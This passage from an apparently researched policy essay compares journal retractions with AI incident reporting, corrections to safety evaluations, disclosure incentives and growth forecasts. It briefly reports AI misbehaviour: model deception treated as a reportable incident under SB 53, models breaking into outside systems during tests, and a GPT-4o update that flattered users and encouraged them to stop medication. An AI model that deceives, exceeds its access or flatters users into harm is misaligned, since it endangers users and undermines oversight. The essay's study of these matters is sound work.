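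Researchers can count retractions because journals publish them, though no law requires it. The AI laws require developers to file reports but keep those reports confidential. To create a similar record for AI, lawmakers would have to make the reports public, not just require more of them.

### A wrong evaluation and no harm

In the earlier example, a scoring bug causes a system card to wrongly describe a model as harmless. The developer finds the bug two months after release. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the model for an attack.

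California's SB 53 doesn't require the developer to file an incident report, because none of the four events that require one has happened. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception probably protects the original card. Repeating the figure in a new document after finding the bug would be much harder to defend. It's less clear whether a developer "makes" a false statement by leaving the old card online, and SB 53 has no express duty to correct a published report.

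A large developer might still be indirectly required to act. SB 53 requires it to follow its own published safety framework, so any promise in the framework to repeat faulty tests becomes enforceable. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, with updates "as appropriate". The corrected result might belong in one of those summaries or updates, but the public wouldn't see it. If the developer later releases a substantially modified version of the model, it has to publish a new report with the results of its risk assessments.

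**New York.** The answer is probably the same once the RAISE Act takes effect, given how closely it follows SB 53.

In the EU, the developer would have no serious incident to report, because nobody has been harmed. But Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that signed the code of practice also promise to update the safety report they give the office if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The developer would have to correct its records for the regulator, but it could still leave the wrong figure in the public system card.

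The rules for high-risk systems would apply only if someone built the model into such a system. From December 2027, a provider who finds that a high-risk system doesn't meet the Act's requirements will have to fix, withdraw or recall it and tell the businesses using it. Discovering that an evaluation was faulty could reveal such a problem. This comes closest to a legal duty to warn people who relied on a wrong result, but the product's failure to meet the requirements triggers it, not the mistake in the document.

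Under US federal guidance, a scoring bug isn't a control incident because it isn't an action by an AI agent. It might count as a near miss if the wrong result had led the developer to contain the model too loosely. Reporting it would be voluntary either way.

If the same evaluation had appeared in a journal, the editor could retract it for honest error, even if its authors objected. A system card has no editor with that power. No law would require the retraction, and the misconduct rules wouldn't apply, so the law is about as weak here for science as it is for AI.

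Outside auditors could partly fill that role. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, one creating state-approved verification organisations and the other a registry of auditors. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to be audited.

### Comparing the two systems

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, which also work reasonably well for retractions:

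| Dimension | Retraction | Legally required AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning, by correcting the literature | learning and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | any reader, to an editor | mainly the developer, to a public authority |
| Type of incident | unreliable findings | safety and security, plus rights in the EU |
| How far the risk has materialised | no harm needed | nearly always actual harm |
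| Enforcement | voluntary | mandatory |
| Anonymity | critics can stay anonymous, but the notice identifies the paper | reports are confidential |
| What happens afterwards | public notice | official review, sometimes shared with other agencies |

Wei and Heim find that a single incident-reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. Industries often run separate systems for the two. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but aviation workers can also send voluntary, confidential reports to a programme run by NASA, which doesn't regulate them. That programme has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would willingly join such a programme,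 because they compete so fiercely.

One weakness of mandatory reporting is that companies look for ways around the definition of what they must report. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their data breach laws, and companies there did not report such breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. SB 53's fourth kind of incident leaves similar room for argument, because a developer has to judge whether a model's deception shows "materially increased" risk.

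For forecasting, the most important difference is that an editor can retract a paper that never hurt anyone, while the AI laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law limited to major harm would cover fewer than 1% of them.

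GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would give regulators far more information, but counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. Judging by the hospital figures, counting all incidents instead of only those that caused major harm would raise the total more than a hundredfold. The AI Incident Database would take over ten years to grow that much at its recent pace of doubling every 1.6 years.

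Analysts could correct for such a jump if they knew what share of incidents each version of the rules captured. In aviation, a study cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper (2025) estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the authorities. To make a similar estimate for AI, researchers would need a second, independent record of the same incidents, but most of the evidence is in the developers' own logs.

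## Who gains and who loses by admitting an error?

Few laws require anyone to correct a published error, whether in a journal or a system card. The public often learns of an error only because somebody who knew about it decided to speak, and that decision depends partly on what the person stands to lose. Researchers have measured those losses for scientists. No comparable measurements exist for AI developers, but what they choose to publish gives some idea of their incentives.

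### What a retraction costs its authors

A retraction also reduces citations to an author's earlier papers. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared these papers with closely matched papers by other scientists. After a single retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The losses affected papers published up to a decade before the retraction, but there were no such losses when the authors had reported the error themselves.

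This doesn't prove that admitting an error earns forgiveness, because authors who choose to report their own errors may have made smaller ones or had better reputations to begin with.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, separated misconduct from honest error. They followed 376 faculty members in US academic medicine who had a retraction, and 759 who published a neighbouring article in the same journal issue. They counted citations only to papers published before the retraction on a different subject. The quality of those papers couldn't have changed, so a fall in citations should reflect what other scientists now thought of the author.

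Citations to this unrelated work fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, with no sign of recovery. The fall was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after an honest mistake. Lu and colleagues found no loss for self-reported errors, but both findings can be true because someone other than the author may find an honest mistake.

Azoulay and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. Suppose readers think an author is reliable with probability *p* and that unreliable authors have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability falls to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α). With *p* at 0.8 and α at 2, it falls to 0.67. If α is 25, because readers think a reliable scientist would almost never do what led to the retraction, it falls to 0.14.

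Eminent scientists lost the most after misconduct, which the model explains less well. If misconduct were as strong a sign of unreliability as these losses suggest, it should account for a smaller share of retractions among eminent scientists than among others, but the shares were about the same. Readers may be overreacting, or they may hear more about scandals involving famous scientists.

Within a team, junior members suffer more from a retraction. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that eminent coauthors of a retracted paper lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent coauthors lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. This doesn't conflict with the result from Azoulay and colleagues, who compared established scientists on different papers and left out students and postdocs.

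Some authors stop publishing altogether. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied 14,579 authors of papers that journals retracted between 1990 and 2015. They excluded batch retractions and authors with several retractions. Of the authors who had left publishing by 2020, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. (The discussion section of the paper omits the first half of that sentence, so it reads as if nearly half of all the authors left.)

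That figure needs a comparison group, because many students publish one paper and then leave research anyway. Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with similar scientists who had published in the same year, and found that those with a retraction left earlier. The gap was larger when the retraction received more online attention, but about three-quarters of the retracted papers had no online mentions in the six months before or after retraction.

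They also fitted a survival model, in which the coefficient for retraction is about 1.75. If that is on a log scale, as the negative coefficients beside it suggest, an author's chance of leaving in a given year is nearly six times as high after a retraction. This estimate is probably too high, because everyone in the model has a retracted paper and so could not have left before publishing it. That makes leaving look unusually rare in the earlier years.

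Over the next five years, authors who stayed kept more of their collaborators than similar scientists did and gained more new ones, although the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. Two of the three researchers disclose that having a paper of their own retracted inspired the study.

### Journals, universities and critics

An editor who retracts a paper has to do months of work, admits that the journal's review failed, and may face a lawsuit. The main outside pressure to retract is the threat of removal from an index such as the Web of Science, which would make the journal much less attractive to authors. That threat is weak, since Richardson and colleagues found that the Web of Science and Scopus each remove around a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth as many as publish suspected paper mill products.

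Universities investigate their own staff, which Richardson and colleagues regard as a conflict of interest. A university that finds misconduct can lose grant money and a well-known scientist. The damage to its academic reputation may be smaller than administrators fear, since *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found no sign that the drop in citations after a retraction spreads to an author's institution.

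The people who find the problems are often volunteers. They may gain some recognition, but others have called them vigilantes or threatened to sue. In 2023 the Harvard professor Francesca Gino sued three academics for $25 million after they used their blog, Data Colada, to describe evidence of fabricated data in her papers. A judge dismissed the defamation claims a year later. Even a failed lawsuit can deter other critics, who may not be able to afford a lawyer.

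Fear of lawsuits is also one reason for vaguely worded retraction notices. Azoulay and colleagues describe single-sentence notices that don't let readers tell fraud from a mistake. They could identify a clearly blameworthy person in only 24 of their 376 cases. Vague wording protects people who committed fraud at the expense of those who made a mistake, because readers who can't tell the two apart will trust an honest author less than they should. That author then has less reason to come forward.

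### Fraud as defection

Richardson describes science as a public goods game, a standard experiment in economics. Five players have $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all five, regardless of who contributed. If everyone puts in $10, the pot grows from $50 to $75 and each player gets $15 back, a profit of $5.

Suppose one player contributes nothing. The pot grows from $40 to $60 and everyone receives $12. The four contributors each make a profit of $2, and the defector makes $12. The group's total profit falls from $25 to $20, but the defector's own profit more than doubles.

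A player gains by defecting because each $10 they put in produces $15, of which they get back only $3. When people play repeatedly, most notice this and contributions shrink. In science, the contribution is honest research, and the payout includes jobs, grants and promotions. Universities hand these out largely by counting papers and citations, which a paper mill can supply. In one survey that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% of medical residents in southwest China admitted to buying, selling or ghostwriting papers, or having someone else write theirs.

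Punishment can keep people contributing if it is likely and severe enough. In the game, contributing costs a player $7, so the fine has to exceed $7 if the organiser catches every defector. If the organiser catches only one in four, the fine has to exceed $28. Richardson's team expects journals to retract about the same share of suspected paper mill papers. Richardson argues that retractions and removals from indexes are too rare to make fraud much less attractive.

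The game describes paper mills better than honest error, since nobody makes a mistake on purpose. But an author who discovers a mistake and says nothing is in a similar position to the defector, keeping the credit for the paper while other researchers waste time on a false result.

### Who knows about an error in an AI evaluation

The developer that runs and publishes a safety evaluation usually also decides who else may check it. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually need the developer's permission to test one before release, to see its internal reasoning or to examine the logs.

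Outside evaluators depend on the companies they assess. An evaluator needs a reputation for honesty, but if it embarrasses a developer, it may not get access to that developer's next model. Access can also come with conditions. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR noted that its other published reports hadn't required such approval.

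Employees are the people most likely to know about an error, and they personally face the consequences of speaking about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

California's SB 53 now protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. An employee who knows only that a scoring bug inflated a safety result might not be protected, unless the company had knowingly repeated the false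 figure. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask for details before buying. Once its product is on sale, it may be less keen for bad news about the model to become public. Ordinary users of a chatbot can do little with an evaluation report.

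### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what AI developers voluntarily disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The fall in scores overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the test also got harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the team made some of the others stricter. The list of companies changed too. Among six companies whose scores fell, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

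Participation is a cleaner measure because it doesn't depend on the indicators. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted a report, compared with only 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The researchers compiled public information for six companies that hadn't submitted a report.

Missing reports also lower the scores. In 2024, the average company's report disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. If the six companies with missing reports had volunteered as much in 2025, the overall average would have been up to 7.7 points higher (6 × 16.6 / 13), which is more than two-fifths of the fall.

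Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk evaluation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because a risk report could help someone sue them, while good capability results help sell a model.

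The Index also covers access for outside researchers, and five companies disclosed how those researchers can get free credits to use their models. Four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored zero on all seven indicators for monitoring after release. One of those indicators is whether the company has a stated policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one of these four companies' models can't know in advance whether the company will sue. The 2025 edition added an indicator for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy.

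Transparency scores ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on whether each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. But companies also face different incentives. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues put Amazon in the same group, but it scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

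### When disclosure pays

A simple rule captures much of this. Someone who knows about an error, and cares only about their own interests, will disclose it when

*D* < *P* × *E*

where *D* is the cost of disclosing the error, *P* is the probability that it will come out anyway, and *E* is the cost if it does. Dividing by *E* gives the break-even probability, *D* / *E*.

Suppose an author discovers an honest mistake in a paper that receives 10 citations a year, and the author's other papers receive 200. If Lu and colleagues are right about self-reported errors, an author who discloses the mistake loses only the 10 citations. If somebody else exposes it, the author also loses 8.2% of the 200, by Azoulay and colleagues' estimate for honest error, or 26.4 in all. Disclosure therefore loses fewer citations on average than silence when the chance of exposure is above 10 / 26.4, or 38%. If colleagues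 treat the silence as misconduct, the author loses the 10 plus 17.6% of the 200, or 45.2, and the threshold falls to 22%.

For most flawed papers, the chance of exposure is probably well below either threshold. If it is 6%, an author who stays silent loses an expected 1.6 citations a year, or 2.7 if colleagues would see it as misconduct, while an author who discloses the error loses 10. A purely selfish author would keep quiet, even though scientists treat people who report their own errors leniently. Some authors come forward anyway, perhaps out of conscience or because they overestimate their chance of being caught.

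The numbers for a developer have to be invented. Suppose a company finds that a scoring bug made its model look safer than it is. Disclosing the bug would cost $4 million in lost sales, legal risk and staff time. Exposure would cost $20 million, because customers would also learn that the company had hidden the bug. Only the company has the test questions and logs, so the chance of exposure is just 5%. The expected cost of silence is therefore $1 million, which is less than the cost of disclosure, so the company says nothing.

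Three reforms would change different parts of the rule:

| Situation | *D* ($ million) | *P* | *E* ($ million) | *P* × *E* ($ million) | Discloses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 4 | 5% | 20 | 1.0 | no |
| Public registry | 4 | 10% | 25 | 2.5 | no |
| Independent access | 4 | 25% | 20 | 5.0 | yes |
| Immunity | 2 | 5% | 20 | 1.0 | no |
| Registry and immunity | 2 | 10% | 25 | 2.5 | yes |

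A public registry makes it easier to spot a result that doesn't fit with others, which raises *P*. It also keeps a concealed error attached to the company's name, which raises *E*. It could raise *D* too by making voluntary corrections more visible, unless they become so common that readers stop treating them as scandals.

Independent access raises *P* directly, because outsiders can rerun the test. Immunity from fines or lawsuits lowers *D*, but does little by itself if the company expects never to be caught. These results depend on the invented figures, but whatever the figures, even a very large penalty won't make disclosure the better choice for the company if *P* is close to zero.

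Whistleblower protection also raises *P*. Suppose 20 employees know about the bug and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, just below the company's break-even probability of 20%. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to 46%, and the company is much better off disclosing the bug itself.

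The rule covers only known errors. A developer that never rechecks its old evaluations has nothing to disclose, so heavy penalties for hiding known errors could discourage it from checking. Independent access reduces this problem because outsiders may find the errors even if the developer doesn't look.

### Immunity in aviation

Aviation has tried immunity for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and reported it to their airline, but the warning never reached TWA.

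The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds out, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

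For the pilot, *D* is little more than the time it takes to fill in a form. Suppose that takes half an hour, and a pilot who stays silent has a 2% chance of a 60-day suspension by the FAA. The expected loss from silence is 1.2 days, so reporting is worthwhile. Immunity is valuable because pilots face a real risk of exposure, since an aircraft at the wrong altitude shows up on a controller's radar.

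In 1968, before the programme began, the FAA promised not to punish people who reported near mid-air collisions, and reports rose sharply. They fell again after it withdrew the promise in the early 1970s. The number of near collisions is unlikely to have risen and fallen so much, so most of the change was probably in willingness to report. The programme's two million reports are weaker evidence that immunity causes people to report, because nobody knows how many would have done so without it.

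AI developers could copy only part of this system. Confidential reports would suit near misses, where other companies need to know what went wrong but not necessarily who was involved. They would not work for a faulty evaluation, because people relying on a system card need to know which card is wrong. A regulator could still promise not to fine a developer that promptly corrects its own card in public.

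The FAA's promise of immunity protects individuals, while most of the penalties in AI law fall on companies. A company could lose customers over a correction even if no regulator punished it. Few companies joined NASA's similar programme for railways, which suggests that immunity alone may not be enough to attract them.

### Why developers might disclose anyway

Developers sometimes volunteer damaging information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, which the public had not known. A company may do this because it expects a leak, wants regulators and customers to trust its other claims, or has staff who think disclosure is right.

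Concern for reputation clearly has some effect. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some also published new information about how they protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose this, whereas 11 of the 16 companies whose voluntary commitments to the Biden administration included protecting their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. However, describing a security policy is much easier than admitting that a safety test was wrong.

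Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all scored near the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

Liability can also favour disclosure. A report on a model's risks gives a plaintiff evidence, but so does an internal email showing that the company knew about a danger and hid it. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over such emails, so a developer that expects to be sued has a higher *P* than one that worries only about journalists. Prompt disclosure also lets business customers protect themselves, which may reduce the harm the company is liable for.

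Economists have a more general argument, called unravelling. If buyers know that a seller has information and the seller won't share it, they assume the worst. Sellers with good news therefore reveal it, then those with average news, until only the worst stay silent. The argument could apply to standard safety tests, because customers can see that a result is missing. It doesn't apply to a scoring bug that customers have no reason to suspect, because they can't tell which companies are hiding one.

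Rival developers have the skill and the motive to find exaggerated claims, and they can rerun a public benchmark on any model they can buy access to, so it is risky to leave a wrong score uncorrected. But they can't check the results of many tests for dangerous capabilities, because those tests are kept private, partly to avoid helping attackers.

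## What growth should be expected of AI corrections?

Retractions that cite AI will probably rise for a few years and then fall. Corrected safety evaluations will probably stay rare until somebody starts a registry, and then jump. Recorded AI incidents will probably keep multiplying until they exceed what incident database editors can process. These forecasts are inferences from the retraction record, not published estimates, and each depends on conditions that could change.

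Raw counts are a poor guide to any of these trends. AI use is growing, so the number of incidents can rise even if each use gets safer. Corrections also arrive late, so counts for recent years are incomplete and make those years look better than they were.

### Dividing incidents by use

The number of incidents equals the amount of AI use times the harm per use. Suppose use doubles every year while harm per use halves every two years:

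| Year | Use | Harm per use | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |

Incidents still double every two years, although each use is getting safer. A database's count also depends on the share of incidents that somebody records.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares generative AI incidents with usage from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on content reports and banned accounts. Its usage index combines users, messages, tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and business spending. The incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

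The fall remains large if any single data series is left out, but each index has only three annual points. Worse recording could also explain the fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage. If the recorded share also fell by 80%, harm per use didn't change. A comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation figures per message fell by about 12%, though better detection may have pushed the moderation figures up.

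*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* examines a narrower case, US conversations in which people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that these rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures about its own models to every chatbot, so its accuracy depends on those figures. The researchers gave a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling.

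Self-driving cars have a better denominator for incident rates because California makes companies report their test miles. Abraham and colleagues found that recorded incidents were flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. With so few incidents, the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that severe crashes are so rare that comparing safety takes data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, reaches that scale. But Waymo analyzed its own cars, so it had a conflict of interest, as a developer does when it writes a system card for its own model.

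Other parts of AI have less satisfactory denominators:

| Denominator | Most useful for | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | retractions | yes |
| Models released | corrected evaluations | mostly, but not models that developers use only internally |
| Evaluations published | corrected evaluations | yes, but nobody appears to keep a total |
| Users, messages and tokens | chatbot incidents | partly, when companies choose to disclose them |
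| Hours of use | incidents of most kinds | rarely |
| Miles driven | self-driving car crashes | yes, for testing in California |
| Business spending on AI | incidents at companies | only as estimates |

Published evaluations are the closest equivalent to published papers. Released models are easier to count, but one system card may report five tests and another fifty.

Incidents would be better measured against hours of use than against the number of users, especially for AI agents. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. If the same million people always gave their agents the longest task possible, the hours of unattended work would grow eightfold in a year.

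### Allowing for late corrections

A simple model of lag assumes that a paper that journals will eventually retract has the same chance of retraction every year until it happens. After *a* years, the share of eventual retractions that have already happened is 1 − 2^(−*a*/*m*), where *m* is the median lag. With a median of two years, the shares are:

| Years since publication | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
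|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share already retracted | 29% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

Suppose journals will eventually retract 100 papers from 2022, 200 from 2023, 400 from 2024 and 800 from 2025. If each year's papers all appear in December, someone who counts retractions at the end of 2026 will find 75, 129, 200 and 234 for those years. The true number doubles every year, but the count seems to double only every 1.8 years and to have almost stopped growing by 2025.

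Dividing each count by the share already retracted estimates the eventual total (234 / 0.29 is about 800). This estimate is sensitive to the median lag, for which Venturini and colleagues give a 95% interval of one to three years for recent papers. Across that interval, the 234 retractions could imply an eventual total of about 470 to 1,130.

Counting by date of retraction creates the opposite error when a problem is new. If journals published 100 papers every January from 2024 onwards that they would eventually retract, they would retract 29 in 2024, 50 in 2025, 65 in 2026 and 75 in 2027. Retractions would rise each year even though the number of these papers published each year stayed the same. Falling totals can mislead too. Zhou and colleagues warn that the recent drop in retractions may reflect the lag between publication and retraction rather than a decline in fraud.

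Abraham and colleagues made a similar correction for AI incidents, using past reporting delays to estimate how many recent incidents had not yet been reported. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. It assumes that the missing reports will eventually arrive, which may be wrong for errors in safety evaluations.

A developer may replace a model within months. Customers then move to the new model, outside testers may lose access to the old one, and the developer's staff start on the next system card. If errors in evaluations took a median of two years to correct, and everyone stopped checking a model after six months, developers would correct only 16% of them. If everyone stopped after three months, developers would correct 8%. Faster releases could therefore halve the number of corrections even if the number of errors stayed the same.

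Two years may be far too long a lag to assume for evaluations, since Anthropic has corrected several system cards within days or weeks. But we would also see only short lags if nobody looked for errors after the first few months, because errors that take longer to find would never be recorded.

An extreme case is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew it after about a week (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*), which left little practical reason to correct any test result for that version. Faults in a shared benchmark are more likely to become known, because developers keep using the benchmark on new models.

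Evidence about an AI incident can disappear along with the model. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that voluntary incident databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, and that investigators often can't explain what went wrong without them. They recommend that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

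### Lessons from medicine and transport

Regulators of medicines and transport have worked with incomplete reports for decades. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies of US systems for reporting adverse (harmful or unexpected) events and compared the rules of 11 systems. They warn that reports can't show how large a risk is without a base rate, such as how many people use the product.

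US vaccine monitoring shows how a base rate helps. People can report an illness that follows a vaccination whether or not the vaccine caused it. Dai and colleagues explain that officials look for illnesses that appear more often than expected, such as myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination.

Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and 20 of them would have developed a certain illness in the next month anyway. Sixty reports of the illness that month would be a warning. Fifteen could also be a warning if doctors report only a tenth of cases, because a harmless vaccine should then produce about two reports. Under-reporting on this scale is realistic, since researchers estimate that more than 90% of suspected drug side effects go unreported.

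These systems are also far larger than any AI incident database. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began merging its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products. The old databases handled about 6 million reports a year, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

Voluntary reporting systems can miss many events even when they protect the people who report. Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while letting anyone else report lesser ones voluntarily. Authorities could widen the rules later, as the FDA did with Sentinel, its programme for monitoring medical products. This makes sense for a new authority with few staff, but it makes growth harder to measure, because there would be few reports at first and every change in the rules would create a jump in the count. The authority could avoid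 these jumps by continuing to publish a count under the original definition.

Mandatory reports have their own flaws. Lin and colleagues note that in the crash reports US regulators require for automated vehicles, some details are unverified, several reports may describe one crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data could look more dangerous than one that relies on customers to report crashes.

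Reports are more useful as leads than as statistics. Academic researchers in a project called RADAR investigated individual cases and found some dangerous drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone. An AI incident database can likewise alert people to a new kind of harm, even if its totals are a poor measure of how common that harm is.

### Forecast for retractions that cite AI

These retractions will grow exponentially only if papers with detectable AI faults keep multiplying and editors keep up with retracting them. Papers with invented references were still multiplying in early 2026, but newer models rarely invent references, so the number of new papers with this fault may peak in 2026 or 2027.

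Retractions over invented references will peak later than the publication of papers containing them. The delay would be two years if every retraction came exactly two years after publication, and shorter if the chance of retraction were the same every year. Either way, these retractions should peak by about 2029, unless publishers start searching their old papers.

Such a search would cause a jump in retractions. Retracting just 5% of the roughly 110,000 papers from 2025 with an invalid reference would add 5,500 retractions, more than half the number of retraction notices journals issued that year. A new category for AI-generated content in the Retraction Watch Database would also cause a jump, but only in the number of retractions with that label.

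Editors' capacity could limit the number of retractions. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) compares the 261,245 cancer papers flagged in the screening by Scancar and colleagues with the roughly 65,000 retractions in the Retraction Watch Database. Even if 30% of the flags are false alarms, journals would need about 20 years to retract the rest at the 2025 rate of about 9,000 a year, and that assumes they retract nothing else. With such a backlog, annual retractions could level off while flawed papers kept accumulating.

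A fall in retractions that cite AI wouldn't necessarily mean that papers written with AI had become more reliable. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) looked for 12 words typical of chatbots in the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024. At least one appeared in 15.8% of retracted papers and 8.1% of published ones. These figures imply that journals had retracted about 0.11% of the papers with such words and 0.05% of the others. The difference doesn't show that AI caused the problems in the retracted papers, and editors may have retracted many of those with such words without mentioning AI.

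### Forecast for corrected safety evaluations

The number of corrected evaluations could grow exponentially if developers published more evaluations every year and gave outsiders enough access to check them. Without that access, the number of people who can rerun a test limits how many errors get corrected. If ten teams can each recheck five evaluations a year, and a fifth of those contain a serious error, there will be ten corrections a year whether developers publish 200 evaluations or 2,000.

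Recorded corrections would jump in a new registry's first year as staff entered old ones from developers' changelogs, and growth estimates should exclude that jump. Even then, the numbers might be too small to show a trend. If the registry recorded 10 serious corrections in one year and 14 in the next, the increase would be 40%, but the 95% interval for the growth rate would run from halving every 18 months to doubling every seven months.

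The number of corrections could fall if developers replaced models faster, kept more tests private or changed figures without notice. Readers might mistake the drop for a sign that evaluations had improved. For the next few years, the number will most likely be low and erratic, with a cluster of corrections whenever someone finds a fault in a popular benchmark.

### Forecast for recorded AI incidents

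Continued exponential growth is most plausible for incidents, because AI use is growing quickly. If the AI Incident Database's annual total keeps doubling every 1.6 to 2.2 years, it will rise from 362 in 2025 to between roughly 930 and 1,330 in 2028, compared with about 750 if growth is linear.

The editors may not be able to record that many. They added about 49 incidents a month in mid-2026, and at a doubling time of 1.6 years they would need to add 100 a month by early 2028. If they can't add more than 100 a month, the annual total will level off at 1,200 however many incidents occur. Software could raise that limit, as it has for the OECD monitor, but it would probably add more duplicates.

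The number of publicly recorded AI incidents would jump if developers released their internal incident records or a law made confidential reports public. A tenfold jump would equal about five years of growth at the recent pace (3.3 doublings). On a logarithmic chart, it would appear as a step, after which the line would continue at its old slope if nothing else had changed. Analysts should therefore estimate growth from the slopes before and after the step.

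The number of recorded incidents could also fall while harm increases. Journalists may stop covering ordinary deepfake scams, and victims may never learn that a caller's voice was artificial.

### The smallest useful data set

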